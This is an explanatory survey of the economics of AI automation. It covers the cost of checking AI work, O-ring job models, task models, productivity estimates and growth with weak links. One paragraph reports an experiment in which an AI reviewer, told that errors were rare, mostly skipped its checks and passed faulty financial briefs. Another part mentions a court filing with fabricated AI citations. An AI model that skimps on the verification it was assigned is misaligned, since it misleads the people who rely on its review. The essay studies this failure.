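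As α rises from 0.25 to 0.77, the firm uses AI only for the easier step, and the cost falls slowly to about $125. Above 0.77, it is cheaper to chain both steps and have the lower-paid worker check the result. The firm no longer needs the specialist, and the cost falls more than thirty times as fast, reaching $42 at an α of 0.9.

Total human hours rise at first, from about 3.3 to 6.2, because the chain succeeds only 16% of the time when the firm switches to it. They don't fall below the old arrangement's total until α reaches about 0.85. A small improvement can therefore eliminate a specialist's job before total hours fall.

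The model's main weakness is that it assumes the checker always recognizes a failed chain, with no extra effort for longer ones. In this example, a $20-an-hour worker has to notice that the specialist's step went wrong. The decisive errors in Wang and colleagues' failed runs typically came early, so a checker would have to infer them from a much later result. If errors are harder to spot in long chains, these chains save checking time but lead to more undetected failures, which are expensive.

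Demirer and colleagues also tested their model against data on occupations and recorded uses of Anthropic's Claude. Steps done by AI tended to be next to each other. AI did a smaller share of the steps in occupations where the steps suited to it were scattered, even when exposure was the same. AI was also more likely to do similar steps in occupations where it did the neighboring steps. All three results fit the model, but a GPT model generated the order of steps in each occupation, so the evidence depends on how realistic those orders are.

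### Whether human checking becomes the limit

If AI work becomes nearly free, checking it could become the main cost. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that people's capacity to verify AI work will limit economic growth. In their model, more computing power and accumulated knowledge make automation exponentially cheaper, while the cost of verification depends on human time and experience. The amount of work AI can do therefore grows faster than the amount people can afford to check.

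Catalini and colleagues note that the first popular uses of AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. For longer work, they expect companies to deploy AI without adequate checks, because the company keeps the profit while others bear much of the risk. They also expect a shortage of qualified checkers, because junior employees learn by doing routine work, and automating that work leaves fewer people with the experience to judge what AI produces.

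In Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), Carl Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute calls the cost of checking AI work a "verification tax". He cites a court filing by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that contained fabricated citations and other AI errors. The firm's own review missed them, and the opposing lawyers found them. The case shows that expert review can fail, but one filing is little evidence of how often it does.

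The argument depends heavily on assuming that verification can't become much cheaper. In *Import AI 447* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the paper's broader message seriously but suspected that its formal theory was there more for show than to support the argument. The claim that companies will check too little also depends on which model is used. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), owners who pay for verification do not necessarily buy too little of it, but when AI failures create a risk shared by all firms, moving some spending from AI capacity to verification makes society better off.

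*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) presents a related model in which the limit depends on the fraction of a task that needs human judgment. If that fraction is above zero, human effort grows in proportion to the size of the work, and better agents only reduce the effort per unit. For example, with 1.5 hours of checking per 10-hour task, people could oversee at most 6.7 times as much work as they could do by hand.

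Checking doesn't have to grow with output, though. In Lijo's model, an employer can stop checking a kind of task after enough clean audits. If 600 audits are enough, they suffice whether the AI goes on to do 600 more tasks or 6,000, apart from occasional samples to detect changes. This works best for standardized tasks done many times. A company that does a task ten times a year can't accumulate enough audits, and a new AI model or a change in the work would require new ones.

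### When machines can check machines

Formal proofs are the most favorable case for automatic checking. Programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, check whether every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic, regardless of who wrote the proof or how long it is. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim, but that doesn't get harder as the proof gets longer. So the amount of verified work can grow greatly without a matching increase in human time.

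Automatic software tests come close to this where they cover everything the program must do. With a free test that catches every failure, an agent that succeeds half the time would need two attempts on average if attempts were independent. The 10-hour task would then cost $100 and take no human time. But agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, as Fithian found in METR's data. If an agent always fails half the tasks, people still have to do that half, so human work averages 5 hours per task across the whole set. Tests also check only what someone thought to include, so a program can pass them without doing what its users need.

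For other work, one AI can review another's output, which can work if the reviewer has something reliable to check against. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a planted wrong figure, with a tool that looked up the original company accounts. No errors got through when the reviewer knew the true error rate, but when it was told the rate was only 3%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error.

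The reviewer corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the mistake, so its failures came from checking too little. An employer could address that by requiring a check of every line. But planted errors can't show whether the reviewer would share the drafter's own misconceptions. The drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so there were none to test this on.

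Catalini and colleagues object to AI checking AI mainly because AI systems can share misconceptions. The size of the problem depends on how much the errors overlap. In the earlier example, a person checks the work and misses one failure in five. If the employer adds a $50 AI review that independently catches four-fifths of what the person misses, the success rate needed for delegation to pay falls from 83% to 57%. If the AI misses exactly the same failures as the person, the review adds cost without catching anything more, and the required success rate rises to 84%. Using a different AI model or giving the reviewer separate evidence might reduce the overlap, but the employer would need audits to find out by how much.

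Work is hardest to check when it has no clear standard of success, as with a strategy memo or an accountant's explanation to the finance director. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues trained an AI grader to choose the better of two pieces of work. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, almost as often as the experts agreed with each other (71%). Neither rate is high enough for an employer to rely on a single verdict, whether from the grader or a human reviewer, when a bad decision costs $20,000.

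*Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that even perfect AI verification would not settle who is responsible for the result, and that in high-stakes fields a person must understand the work and accept responsibility for using it. Where the law requires a named professional to approve each result, some human work will remain however good the AI becomes. Elsewhere, a company can accept responsibility without reading everything, as manufacturers do when they guarantee products they have only sampled. Catalini and colleagues expect a market for insuring AI work. At a 0.5% failure rate, the expected damage in the $20,000 example is $100 a task, less than the $150 cost of a 1.5-hour check. Someone would still have to audit several hundred tasks to give an insurer evidence of that failure rate.

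## O-ring models of jobs with interdependent tasks

An employer who compares costs one task at a time can make the wrong choice when tasks depend on each other, as the accountant's do. Economists describe such work with the O-ring model, in which output depends on the quality of each task multiplied together, so one badly done task spoils the whole output.

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, proposed the model to explain how small differences in skill could produce enormous differences in income between countries. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the launch temperature made one kind, seals called O-rings, malfunction. For a product that takes n tasks,

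output = maximum output × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where each q is the share of the product's value that survives that task on average. Ten tasks at 95% yield 0.95^10, or about 60% of the maximum. At 99% they yield 90%.

The formula resembles r^n, the chance that an agent gets through n steps, but it covers mediocre work as well as fatal errors. A q of 95% can mean that the product has a 5% chance of being made worthless, or that it always loses 5% of its value. Kremer also assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so a restaurant can't make up for a mediocre chef by hiring a second one.

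Multiplication makes the tasks complementary. If nine tasks are perfect, raising the tenth from 50% to 100% adds half of the maximum output. If the other nine are at 80%, the same improvement adds only 7% of the maximum.

### How automating one task changes the others

In Kremer's basic model, each task has its own worker. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) instead model one worker who does all the tasks in a fixed amount of time. The more time she spends on a task, the better she does it. Her employer can rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality, which leaves her more time for the others. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

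The economist Alex Imas explains the formula in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* Suppose the worker has h hours and adds a units of quality to a task for each hour she spends on it. If machines of quality m take over k of her n tasks, she divides her time equally among the others, and

output = m^k × (a × h/(n − k))^(n − k)

The simplest case has two tasks and a × h = 1, so the worker's quality on each task equals the share of her time she spends on it. Without a machine, she splits her time evenly and reaches 0.5 on both tasks, so output is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine of quality m does one task, she spends all her time on the other and does it perfectly, so output is m. The machine is therefore worth using if m exceeds 0.25, even though she reached 0.5 on that task herself. An employer who compared her with the machine on that task alone would wrongly reject any machine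 with quality between 0.25 and 0.5. Gans and Goldfarb's first result is that task-by-task reasoning is incomplete, because automating one task changes what the worker can do on the others.

Using the machine on both tasks gives m², which is more than m only if m exceeds 1, meaning the machine is better than a person who spends all their time on one task. With three tasks, the machine needs a quality above about 0.15 to be worth using on one task, above 0.25 for a second, and above 1 for the last. Gans and Goldfarb describe this as a rising barrier to automating the last tasks.

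Their second result is that employers may automate tasks in bundles. Suppose perfect output in the three-task job is worth $100, and the machine costs $20 in rent for each task it does. Unaided, the worker produces $3.70. A machine with an m of 0.9 raises this to $22.50 if it does one task, but the $18.80 gain is less than the rent. If it does two, output rises to $81 for $40 in rent. The employer automates nothing until m reaches about 0.66, and then automates two tasks at once. Demirer and colleagues' model of AI chains has similar jumps, but they come from the order of the steps.

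Third, labor income can rise under partial automation. In the two-task job, with perfect output again worth $100, a free machine with an m of 0.9 raises output from $25 to $90. The job still produces nothing without the worker, so she could be worth far more to the employer than before.

### What the wage changes

If the machine does both tasks, however, the employer saves her wage. With an m of 0.9, full automation yields $81, while keeping the worker yields $90 minus her wage. Full automation is therefore more profitable whenever she earns more than $9, even though it makes the product worse.

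| Machine quality (m) | Output with the worker on one task | Output with no worker | Highest wage at which she keeps the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $25 | $6.25 | $18.75 |
| 0.5 | $50 | $25 | $25 |
| 0.75 | $75 | $56.25 | $18.75 |
| 0.9 | $90 | $81 | $9 |
| 0.99 | $99 | $98.01 | $0.99 |

The worker's output keeps rising as the machine improves, but the most she can earn falls steadily as m rises above 0.5, and it never exceeds the $25 she could produce unaided. A bottleneck task, one that limits total output however well the other tasks are done, protects her job only while her work on it is worth more to the employer than her pay. The value of her work is what she adds beyond what the machine would do on that task.

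In this example, labor income can rise above $25 only if the last task is harder or more expensive to automate. If the machine can't do it at all, the employer would pay up to $90 to keep the worker. If the machine can do it but costs $10 per task, that limit is $19 instead of $9.

Marginal Revolution's post about the paper, *O-Ring Automation*, concluded that labor's share of income was "unlikely to collapse". That doesn't follow if machines become good and cheap enough at every task. Gans is more cautious in his 2026 essay *The Last Ten Per Cent*, writing that once full automation becomes credible, the effect on wages is less predictable, because the worker may contribute more while the employer's alternative to her also improves. In *Import AI 440*, Jack Clark likewise expects people to get better at the remaining work until it is automated too.

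The last task is the hardest to automate without losing quality, but Imas argues that employers try hardest to automate it because doing so saves the most money. Suppose automating one task costs $10 million. If a person still has to do 19 other tasks, the employer spends the $10 million and keeps paying the wage. If it is the only task left, the same investment eliminates the job.

From this, Imas concludes that jobs made up of a few core tasks are most at risk, even if AI does little of the work today. His main examples are warehouse work and long-haul trucking. About 3 million people in the US drive trucks for a living. By contrast, a management consultant does at least seven or eight complementary tasks, so AI that prepares the slides may give the consultant more time for clients.

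But the number of tasks depends on how the job is divided. Kremer notes that a waiter's work can be treated as one task with a q of 0.97, or as three (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the check) with a q of about 0.99 each. Having eight tasks would also give consultants little protection if one AI learned to do all eight at about the same time. A reader commenting on Imas's essay predicts that such jobs would end abruptly. Employers might invest nothing until all but one of the tasks had been automated elsewhere, then replace the whole job at once.

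### Which jobs are multiplicative

The model fits some jobs much better than others. In *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, Jones distinguishes O-ring jobs from "foolproof" ones, in which two mediocre workers can do the work of one excellent worker. Sorting a backlog of receipts is probably foolproof, because a mistake on one doesn't spoil the others. Ten batches sorted at 95% quality give 95% of the maximum output, compared with about 60% if the qualities multiplied. A cheap, fairly good AI can replace people in such work without needing a person to perfect the last task.

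Kremer also discusses exceptions, such as when two people share a critical task like flying an airplane and one can back up the other. Two pilots who each fail 10% of the time, independently, both fail only 1% of the time. The better one pilot is, the less the other's skill matters, which is the reverse of the O-ring model. An AI used as a backup could therefore make a worker's skill less valuable.

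In other work, people can catch a mistake before anyone builds on it. Kremer's example is Rembrandt's workshop, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the earlier work was acceptable. The most skilled workers should take the last stages, because a mistake there wastes more finished work. If AI remains less reliable than people, people should do the final stages for the same reason.

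The focus mechanism also requires that extra time improve the remaining work. If the accountant can explain the month's results perfectly well in an hour, giving her ten hours would not improve the explanation. The employer then gains only by giving her other work or paying for fewer hours.

*Automation Enables Specialization*, a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, supports the mechanism. Cashiers normally scan purchases and collect payment, and those who scanned faster took longer over payments. In the experiment, they rotated between this job and one in which they only scanned. Without payments to handle, the cashiers put more effort into scanning and became more productive. However, the experiment doesn't show that the qualities of the two tasks multiply, or that a similar gain would occur in office work.

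Doing one task can also keep a worker good at another. In the model in *Workflows and Automation*, automating the first few of a group of related tasks adds little or no output, because workers keep doing some of them to stay productive at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more. An accountant who no longer matches bank statements might become worse at noticing suspicious contracts, which would cancel some of the benefit of the time she saves.

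Imas's version of the model also assumes that the worker is equally productive at every task, an assumption that Freund and Mann (2026) drop in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*. When a machine takes over one task, the others matter more, so the effect on a worker's wage depends on all her skills. Software that takes over matching could hurt an accountant who is excellent at matching and poor at explaining, even if it helps her colleague. Freund and Mann estimate that moderate exposure to AI benefits workers on average.

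### Redesigning the job around the bottleneck

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker keeps every task that the machine doesn't take, but an employer could also divide those tasks differently. Suppose five accountants each spend a fifth of their time deciding how to record unusual contracts, and AI takes over everything else. Under the focus mechanism, each could spend five times as long on those decisions. The employer could instead give all the decisions to one accountant and cut the other four jobs, even though the bottleneck task would still be done by a person.

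The employer's choice depends on whether more careful decisions are worth four salaries, and on how much is lost when one person takes over the others' contracts. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models what is lost when a job's tasks are separated. In a weak bundle little is lost, so AI takes some tasks and the job becomes narrower. In a strong bundle more is lost, so AI helps with the work but a person stays responsible for all of it.

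According to a Princeton summary of that research, a bundle of tasks can be strong because actions must be synchronized, because knowledge gained in one task helps in another, or because an employer can measure the results only jointly. The summary also warns that if coordination becomes easier, AI will take over more tasks and leave only "shells of jobs". More people could then do the remaining work, and pay would fall.

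An employer can also make tasks less dependent on each other. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *AI Adoption and Systemwide Change*, show that relying on AI makes decisions vary more, which causes problems when decisions in different parts of an organization interact. A modular organization avoids these problems by making the tasks independent. For example, a company might require standard terms in all its contracts, so that the accountant's hardest decision rarely arises. That would remove the bottleneck without better AI, but the company would lose the flexibility to use unusual contracts.

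Redesign can make jobs broader or narrower. In the long-run version of Demirer and colleagues' model, a broad job requires more skills and so a higher wage, while dividing it requires workers to hand unfinished work to each other. AI can reduce both drawbacks, so the model doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans finds that automation splits a job if the machine has standardized interfaces, but can widen it if operating the machine takes the worker's knowledge of the context. A hospital whose AI reads scans could have one clinician both advise other doctors and oversee the AI, or hire a specialist for each task.

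Freelance work gives an early view of such changes, because clients can easily buy a single task or a new combination of tasks. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) of OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork studied job postings that asked for AI skills, AI tools or improvements to AI output. These postings contained slightly more tasks than others, in combinations that were less common before generative AI. Their fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher than for other postings in the same category and month.

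Between early 2023 and early 2025, Upwork postings for content writing, a common use of ChatGPT, fell at more than twice the rate of postings overall. This is consistent with content writing being a weak bundle, since a client can separate a blog post from a larger project and have ChatGPT draft it. But Chin and colleagues only describe the market and can't show that AI caused either change. Projects with larger budgets may also simply be more difficult.

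There is even less evidence from ordinary employers. In his March 2026 lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, David Autor of MIT wrote that "we know almost nothing" about how organizations must change to adopt AI, because research and theory had focused on individual workers.

### When more output per worker means fewer workers

In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans, who quotes the remark, asks when the remaining 10% becomes a better job and when it becomes a smaller one. If AI takes over 90% of a lawyer's hours, each lawyer can handle ten times as many cases. All the lawyers will then keep their jobs only if clients bring ten times as many cases or the lawyers spend the extra time on better work.

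Imas illustrates this with a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker can now make ten, and customers still want only ten a day in total, the firm needs one worker. If the lower price attracts enough new customers, the firm hires more workers. Employment rises if the price elasticity of demand is above 1, meaning that a small fall in price raises the quantity sold by a larger percentage, and falls if it is below 1.

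If the price falls in proportion to the labor each calculator takes and the elasticity stays constant, making workers g times as productive multiplies the number of jobs by

g^(elasticity − 1)

With g = 10, the firm needs about 3 workers at an elasticity of 0.5, 10 at an elasticity of 1 and 32 at an elasticity of 1.5. The same calculation applies if g comes from the focus mechanism, provided customers value better work as they would value more of it. If they don't, an employer can keep the old quality and pay for less time. In the two-task job with m = 0.9, the worker could match her old output of 0.25 in 28% of her former hours.

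A company needs its books closed only once a month, however cheap closing them becomes, so its demand for this task is inelastic. Its accountant would keep her hours only if the company wanted more of her other work, such as cost analysis. Across the market, cheaper accounting might also attract small businesses that now do without an accountant.

Bank tellers are the usual example of a job that survived automation. Cash machines took over much of their work, but teller employment did not collapse, and tellers moved towards advising and selling to customers. Gans and Goldfarb cite this as evidence against treating tasks as separable. But as Gans notes in his essay, reorganized work and growing demand often occur together, so the tellers' history can't show how much the focus mechanism contributed.

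Wages and employment can also move in opposite directions. Gans describes work by Autor and Neil Thompson on what happens when automation removes the less expert part of a job. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the unusual cases and client questions that remain require more expertise. Fewer people qualify, so the number of clerks may fall while their wages rise. If automation removes the most expert part instead, more people can do what is left, so employment may rise while wages fall.

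## Task models of automation and economic growth

A drop in accounting jobs does not necessarily reduce total employment. Accountants who leave can take other jobs, and companies that spend less on accounting have more to spend elsewhere. Economists study these wider effects with task models, in which firms assign each production task to either labor or capital (machines and software).

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) use a task model to separate the effects of technology on the demand for labor. The displacement effect reduces demand because machines take over tasks that people did. The productivity effect raises demand for people in the remaining tasks because lower costs let firms produce more. Technology can also create new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines.

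Suppose a product takes ten tasks, each costing $100 in wages, and AI takes over two of them. Each unit then needs 20% less labor, so sales must grow by 25% to keep employment the same. If the AI costs $95 a task, the price can fall only from $1,000 to $990, and sales are very unlikely to grow that much. If it costs $5 a task, the price can fall to $810, and sales grow by 25% if the price elasticity of demand is about 1.06. An AI that is barely cheaper than people can therefore hurt workers more than one that is far cheaper. Labor's share of costs falls in both cases, to 81% with the $95 AI and 99% with the $5 AI.

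The company might also create new tasks, such as auditing the AI's work. These tasks raise the demand for labor only while people do them better or more cheaply than AI, and people are less certain to keep that advantage over a technology that can learn many kinds of work.

### What a longer time horizon changes

In a task model, a longer time horizon means that machines can feasibly do more tasks. A firm will still use a machine for a task only if

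machine's hourly cost / machine's output per hour < hourly wage / worker's output per hour

A time horizon doesn't show whether this condition holds. Taylor (2026), in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*, summarizes a study by Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin and Nadav Tadelis that found a roughly thousandfold fall in the price businesses pay for a given level of AI ability. But the machine's cost has to include checking and repair, which would come to $160 in the earlier 10-hour example at 99% success even if the AI were free.

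### Adding up exposed tasks

Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and colleagues built the best-known index of exposure to AI by rating tasks from O*NET, a US government database covering about 1,000 occupations. They counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. They scored each occupation by adding up its exposed tasks, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplementary ones.

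If AI halves the time needed for tasks that fill 60% of a worker's hours, it saves 30% of the worker's total hours, before subtracting the time spent checking the results. An exposure of 60% therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 60% of the job.

The share of an occupation's tasks that are exposed to AI can be very different from the share of working time those tasks take. In *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found that 44% of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed, including planning treatments and keeping records, but that these take only 16% of working time. Weighting tasks by time lowered the exposure of most occupations but raised it for the most exposed. It also replaced 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations, with analytical jobs taking the place of clerical ones. The time estimates are rough because they rely partly on a language model's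 judgments of which tasks take longer.

Adding up scores also treats tasks as independent, unlike the O-ring models of a single job. The newsletter *How to AI?* illustrates this with estimates that Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne made before language models, which put the probability of automation at 94% for accountants and 98% for bookkeeping clerks. The number of US accountants has since grown, while official projections show a decline for bookkeeping clerks. Frey and Osborne were estimating what technology could do, not forecasting employment, but no one could have predicted this difference from their nearly identical scores. An accountant who uses software to keep the books still has to interpret tax law and sign audits, whereas a bookkeeping clerk has little other work.

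### Acemoglu's 2024 estimate

Exposure scores were also the starting point for a widely discussed estimate of AI's effect on productivity. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first appeared as a draft in 2024, estimated the growth in total factor productivity, or output for a given amount of labor and capital. The method rests on Hulten's theorem, which says that for small changes, the economy-wide gain equals the cost saving on the affected tasks multiplied by their share of the economy. *AI Economics* (2026) writes the calculation as

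productivity gain ≈ task scope × feasibility × labor share × gain per task

In the April 2024 draft, the inputs were roughly as follows:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Task scope: share of work exposed to AI | 20% |
| Feasibility: share of that work for which AI would pay within ten years | 23% |
| Labor share: labor's share of costs in those tasks | 57% |
| Gain per task: average saving in labor costs | 27% |
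| Product: productivity gain over ten years | 0.71% |

Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) stressed that the 0.71% was for the whole decade, or about 0.07% a year. Acemoglu lowered the ten-year figure to less than 0.55% to allow for tasks that are harder for AI to learn than those in the early experiments.

Three of the four inputs are outdated because AI has improved since they were estimated. The 20% came from ratings made when GPT-4, which had a 50% horizon of a few minutes, was current. The 23% came from research on computer vision that predates the fall in the price of language models. The 27% is the average of two experiments in which people worked with early AI assistants, while agents can now complete many tasks themselves. The fourth input, the labor share, doesn't depend on what AI can do.

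The result is very sensitive to the values that replace Acemoglu's inputs, and nobody has measured all of them. With a task scope of 40%, a feasibility of 80% and a gain per task of 50%, the same multiplication gives 9% over ten years. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his inputs and arrived at about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his estimate.

Better inputs would not fix every problem with Acemoglu's estimate. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that it leaves out the most important ways AI could raise growth, such as by speeding up research. The calculation also holds each task's share of costs fixed, which is reasonable for a gain of 0.7% but not when AI makes a large part of the work almost free.

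### The limit set by slow tasks

A simple formula shows what happens when AI speeds up some work enormously and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose AI does a share s of each hour's work A times faster. That part now takes s/A hours and the rest still takes 1 − s, so output per hour is multiplied by

1/(s/A + 1 − s)

| Share of work time sped up | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
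| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

If AI did half the work instantly, output per hour would only double. If it did 90% instantly, output would rise tenfold, and at 99% it would rise a hundredfold. Once AI is fast at most of the work, extending it to the remaining tasks therefore raises output much more than making it faster.

The formula assumes that people can shift the time they save to the slow tasks, and that every unit of output needs the same amount of each task.

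### How far one task can replace another

Fixed proportions are an extreme case. A company with cheap AI analysis might use more analysis and fewer meetings, for example. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily it can do this. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, the company uses about σ% more of it relative to the other. When σ is the same for all tasks, output per hour is multiplied by

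[s × A^(σ − 1) + (1 − s)]^(1/(σ − 1))

When σ = 0, this is the fixed-proportions formula. When σ is between 0 and 1, the gain is larger but still limited, because every task remains essential. When σ is 1 or more, output becomes infinite if a task becomes infinitely fast.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate a much smaller gain from infinitely productive AI:

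(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the automated tasks' share of the economy's costs. The result is smaller because the labor and machines in all other tasks stay fixed, so the people whose work AI takes over add nothing elsewhere. If those people and the machines from the automated tasks could move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, output would be higher by a further factor of 1/(1 − s). The table shows both results when AI makes half the work instantaneous.

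| Elasticity σ | Output if freed workers and machines stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.75 | 8.0 | 16.0 |

Some estimates of the gain from automation are very low because they assume that freed workers stay idle. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a calculation by Charles Jones in which replacing half of all inputs, including all cognitive labor, raises GDP by only 19%. That matches the result for a σ of 0.2 when freed workers stay idle. If they could all move to the remaining tasks, output would more than double. An accountant can't become an electrician overnight, so the gain would be closer to the low figure at first and rise as people retrained.

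Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. At a σ of 0.3, even free, unlimited software would therefore raise GDP by less than 1% if nothing else changed, and by about 3% if the freed resources moved elsewhere. These figures exclude gains from any inventions the software might lead to.

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 in their main calculations. They base it on studies of how easily firms substitute between capital and labor, and on spending on computers. Computing power has grown enormously, but the share of US business income paid for computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. With σ above 1, falling computer prices would have increased that share.

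### Growth with weak links

Jones and Tonetti, both at Stanford, call bottleneck tasks "weak links". They studied how quickly an economy with weak links would grow as AI automated more of it. To find a realistic starting point, they first estimated how automation had contributed to US growth since 1950.

One paper used ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate what share of them machines did in each decade. By ChatGPT's estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in the private business sector in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Firms therefore automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, which halves those tasks every 40 years.

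Combining these figures with official statistics, Jones and Tonetti estimated that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. These improvements raised productivity mainly because firms kept automating new tasks. If firms had stopped doing so in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened, even if machines had improved just as quickly.

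These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgments. If the true automation rate is half as high, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

For the future, Jones and Tonetti added a feedback loop, in which research produces ideas that improve machines, and better machines automate more tasks, including research itself. They simulated it at two speeds:

- **Historical speed.** If machines improve as they have across the private business sector, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth. An earlier version of the paper had put this at 19%, according to Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026).
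- **The speed of the computer industry.** If all machines improve as fast as those in computer manufacturing, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In newer simulations that Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, presented in May, it reaches 13% by 2040.

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the strength of the feedback, which is approximately

(growth in people's productivity at their tasks + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth in output

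When this ratio is above 1, growth keeps accelerating. At the historical rate of automation, the ratio is (0.5% + 1.7%/0.7)/3%, or just under 1. At the computer industry's automation rate of 4%, it is about 2, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so some limit outside the model would apply by then. Even in this simulation, the explosion takes decades because it can't happen until the last human tasks are automated.

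Those last tasks also determine who gets the income. In one version of the simulations, people always do 3% of tasks. Machines eventually make everything else so abundant that growth slows to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve, and labor's share of income approaches 100%. In another version, machines eventually do every task and labor's share falls to zero. At the historical speed of automation, growth and income follow indistinguishable paths in both versions for the first 75 years, so decades of steady growth would not show whether labor's share would eventually approach 100% or fall to zero.

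*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement over AI and growth to how seriously each side takes weak links. Jones points out that electricity, engines and computers spread through the US economy while growth stayed near 2% a year.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) replies that AI differs from earlier machines because what it learns on one task carries over to others. If so, the historical automation rate, from data ending between 2017 and 2023, would be far too low. The post also argues that σ stops mattering for this question once the remaining weak links no longer involve human labor. For example, energy might still limit growth without giving people more work.

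Jones and Tonetti's simulations support part of this argument, since faster automation changes their results dramatically. However, the post's evidence for a faster rate includes METR's time horizons, which measure how quickly AI is improving at a set of mostly software tasks, whereas ChatGPT was estimating what share of tasks firms had actually automated. METR's suite contains nothing like Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may need people for decades, which include calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects robots to close this gap by about 2030.

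### When AI can do all essential work

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI will be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the available computing power will keep growing. He classes work as a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without it, and as supplementary otherwise. Producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science are likely bottlenecks. Hospitality, the arts and academic economics may be supplementary.

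Under these assumptions, AI eventually automates all bottleneck work. If one essential kind of work were still done only by people, its price would rise without limit as AI produced more and more of everything else. Automating that work would eventually be worth the compute, however much it took.

People can still earn wages after this, because every hour they work saves compute. But if $10 of compute can replicate an hour of the accountant's most compute-intensive task, nobody will pay her more than $10 an hour. Supplementary work may remain entirely human, but its pay has the same limit, since employers would automate it if it cost more. Output grows with compute while wages do not, so labor's share of income falls towards zero.

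When AI becomes able to do a worker's last remaining task, the effect on her wage depends on whether compute or AI's ability was limiting automation. If AI can already do the task but compute is scarce, employers automate it only when the compute costs no more than she does, so her wage doesn't drop suddenly. If compute is plentiful but AI can't do the task yet, her skill may be scarce enough to earn $80 an hour. Her wage then drops to $10 as soon as AI learns the task. When AI learns one of her earlier tasks, her wage can rise or fall, because she can still move to the others.

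Growing time horizons show that AI is becoming more capable. If compute is also cheap enough for employers to use each new ability immediately, a sudden drop in wages is more likely. Automation would then raise some workers' pay until AI could do their last remaining task, so a raise would not guarantee that their jobs were safe.

Restrepo also proves that total wages can't fall below their level before AI if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If total wages did fall, a group of workers could separate from the AI economy, produce as they did before, and earn more. This argument fails if the group also needs land or energy, because it would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo expects any resulting loss to be limited, since AI can help expand the supply of energy and even land. He adds that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still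 rise, though a worker who owns no land could still be worse off.

Restrepo's results are consistent with Jones and Tonetti's, whose simulations with full automation also end with labor receiving none of the income. But Restrepo assumes that AI will be able to do every task, while Jones and Tonetti leave that open and ask how long it would take to reach that point.

### Jobs that change instead of disappearing

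AI can change what a worker's skills are worth well before it can do all her tasks. Suppose the accountant from the earlier example is 50% better than average at matching and 20% worse at explaining, while her colleague is 20% worse at matching and 50% better at explaining. If wages are proportional to the geometric mean of the two skills, they earn the same. If AI takes over matching, their wages depend only on explaining. Leaving aside any change that affects them both, the first accountant's wage falls by 27% and her colleague's rises by 37%.

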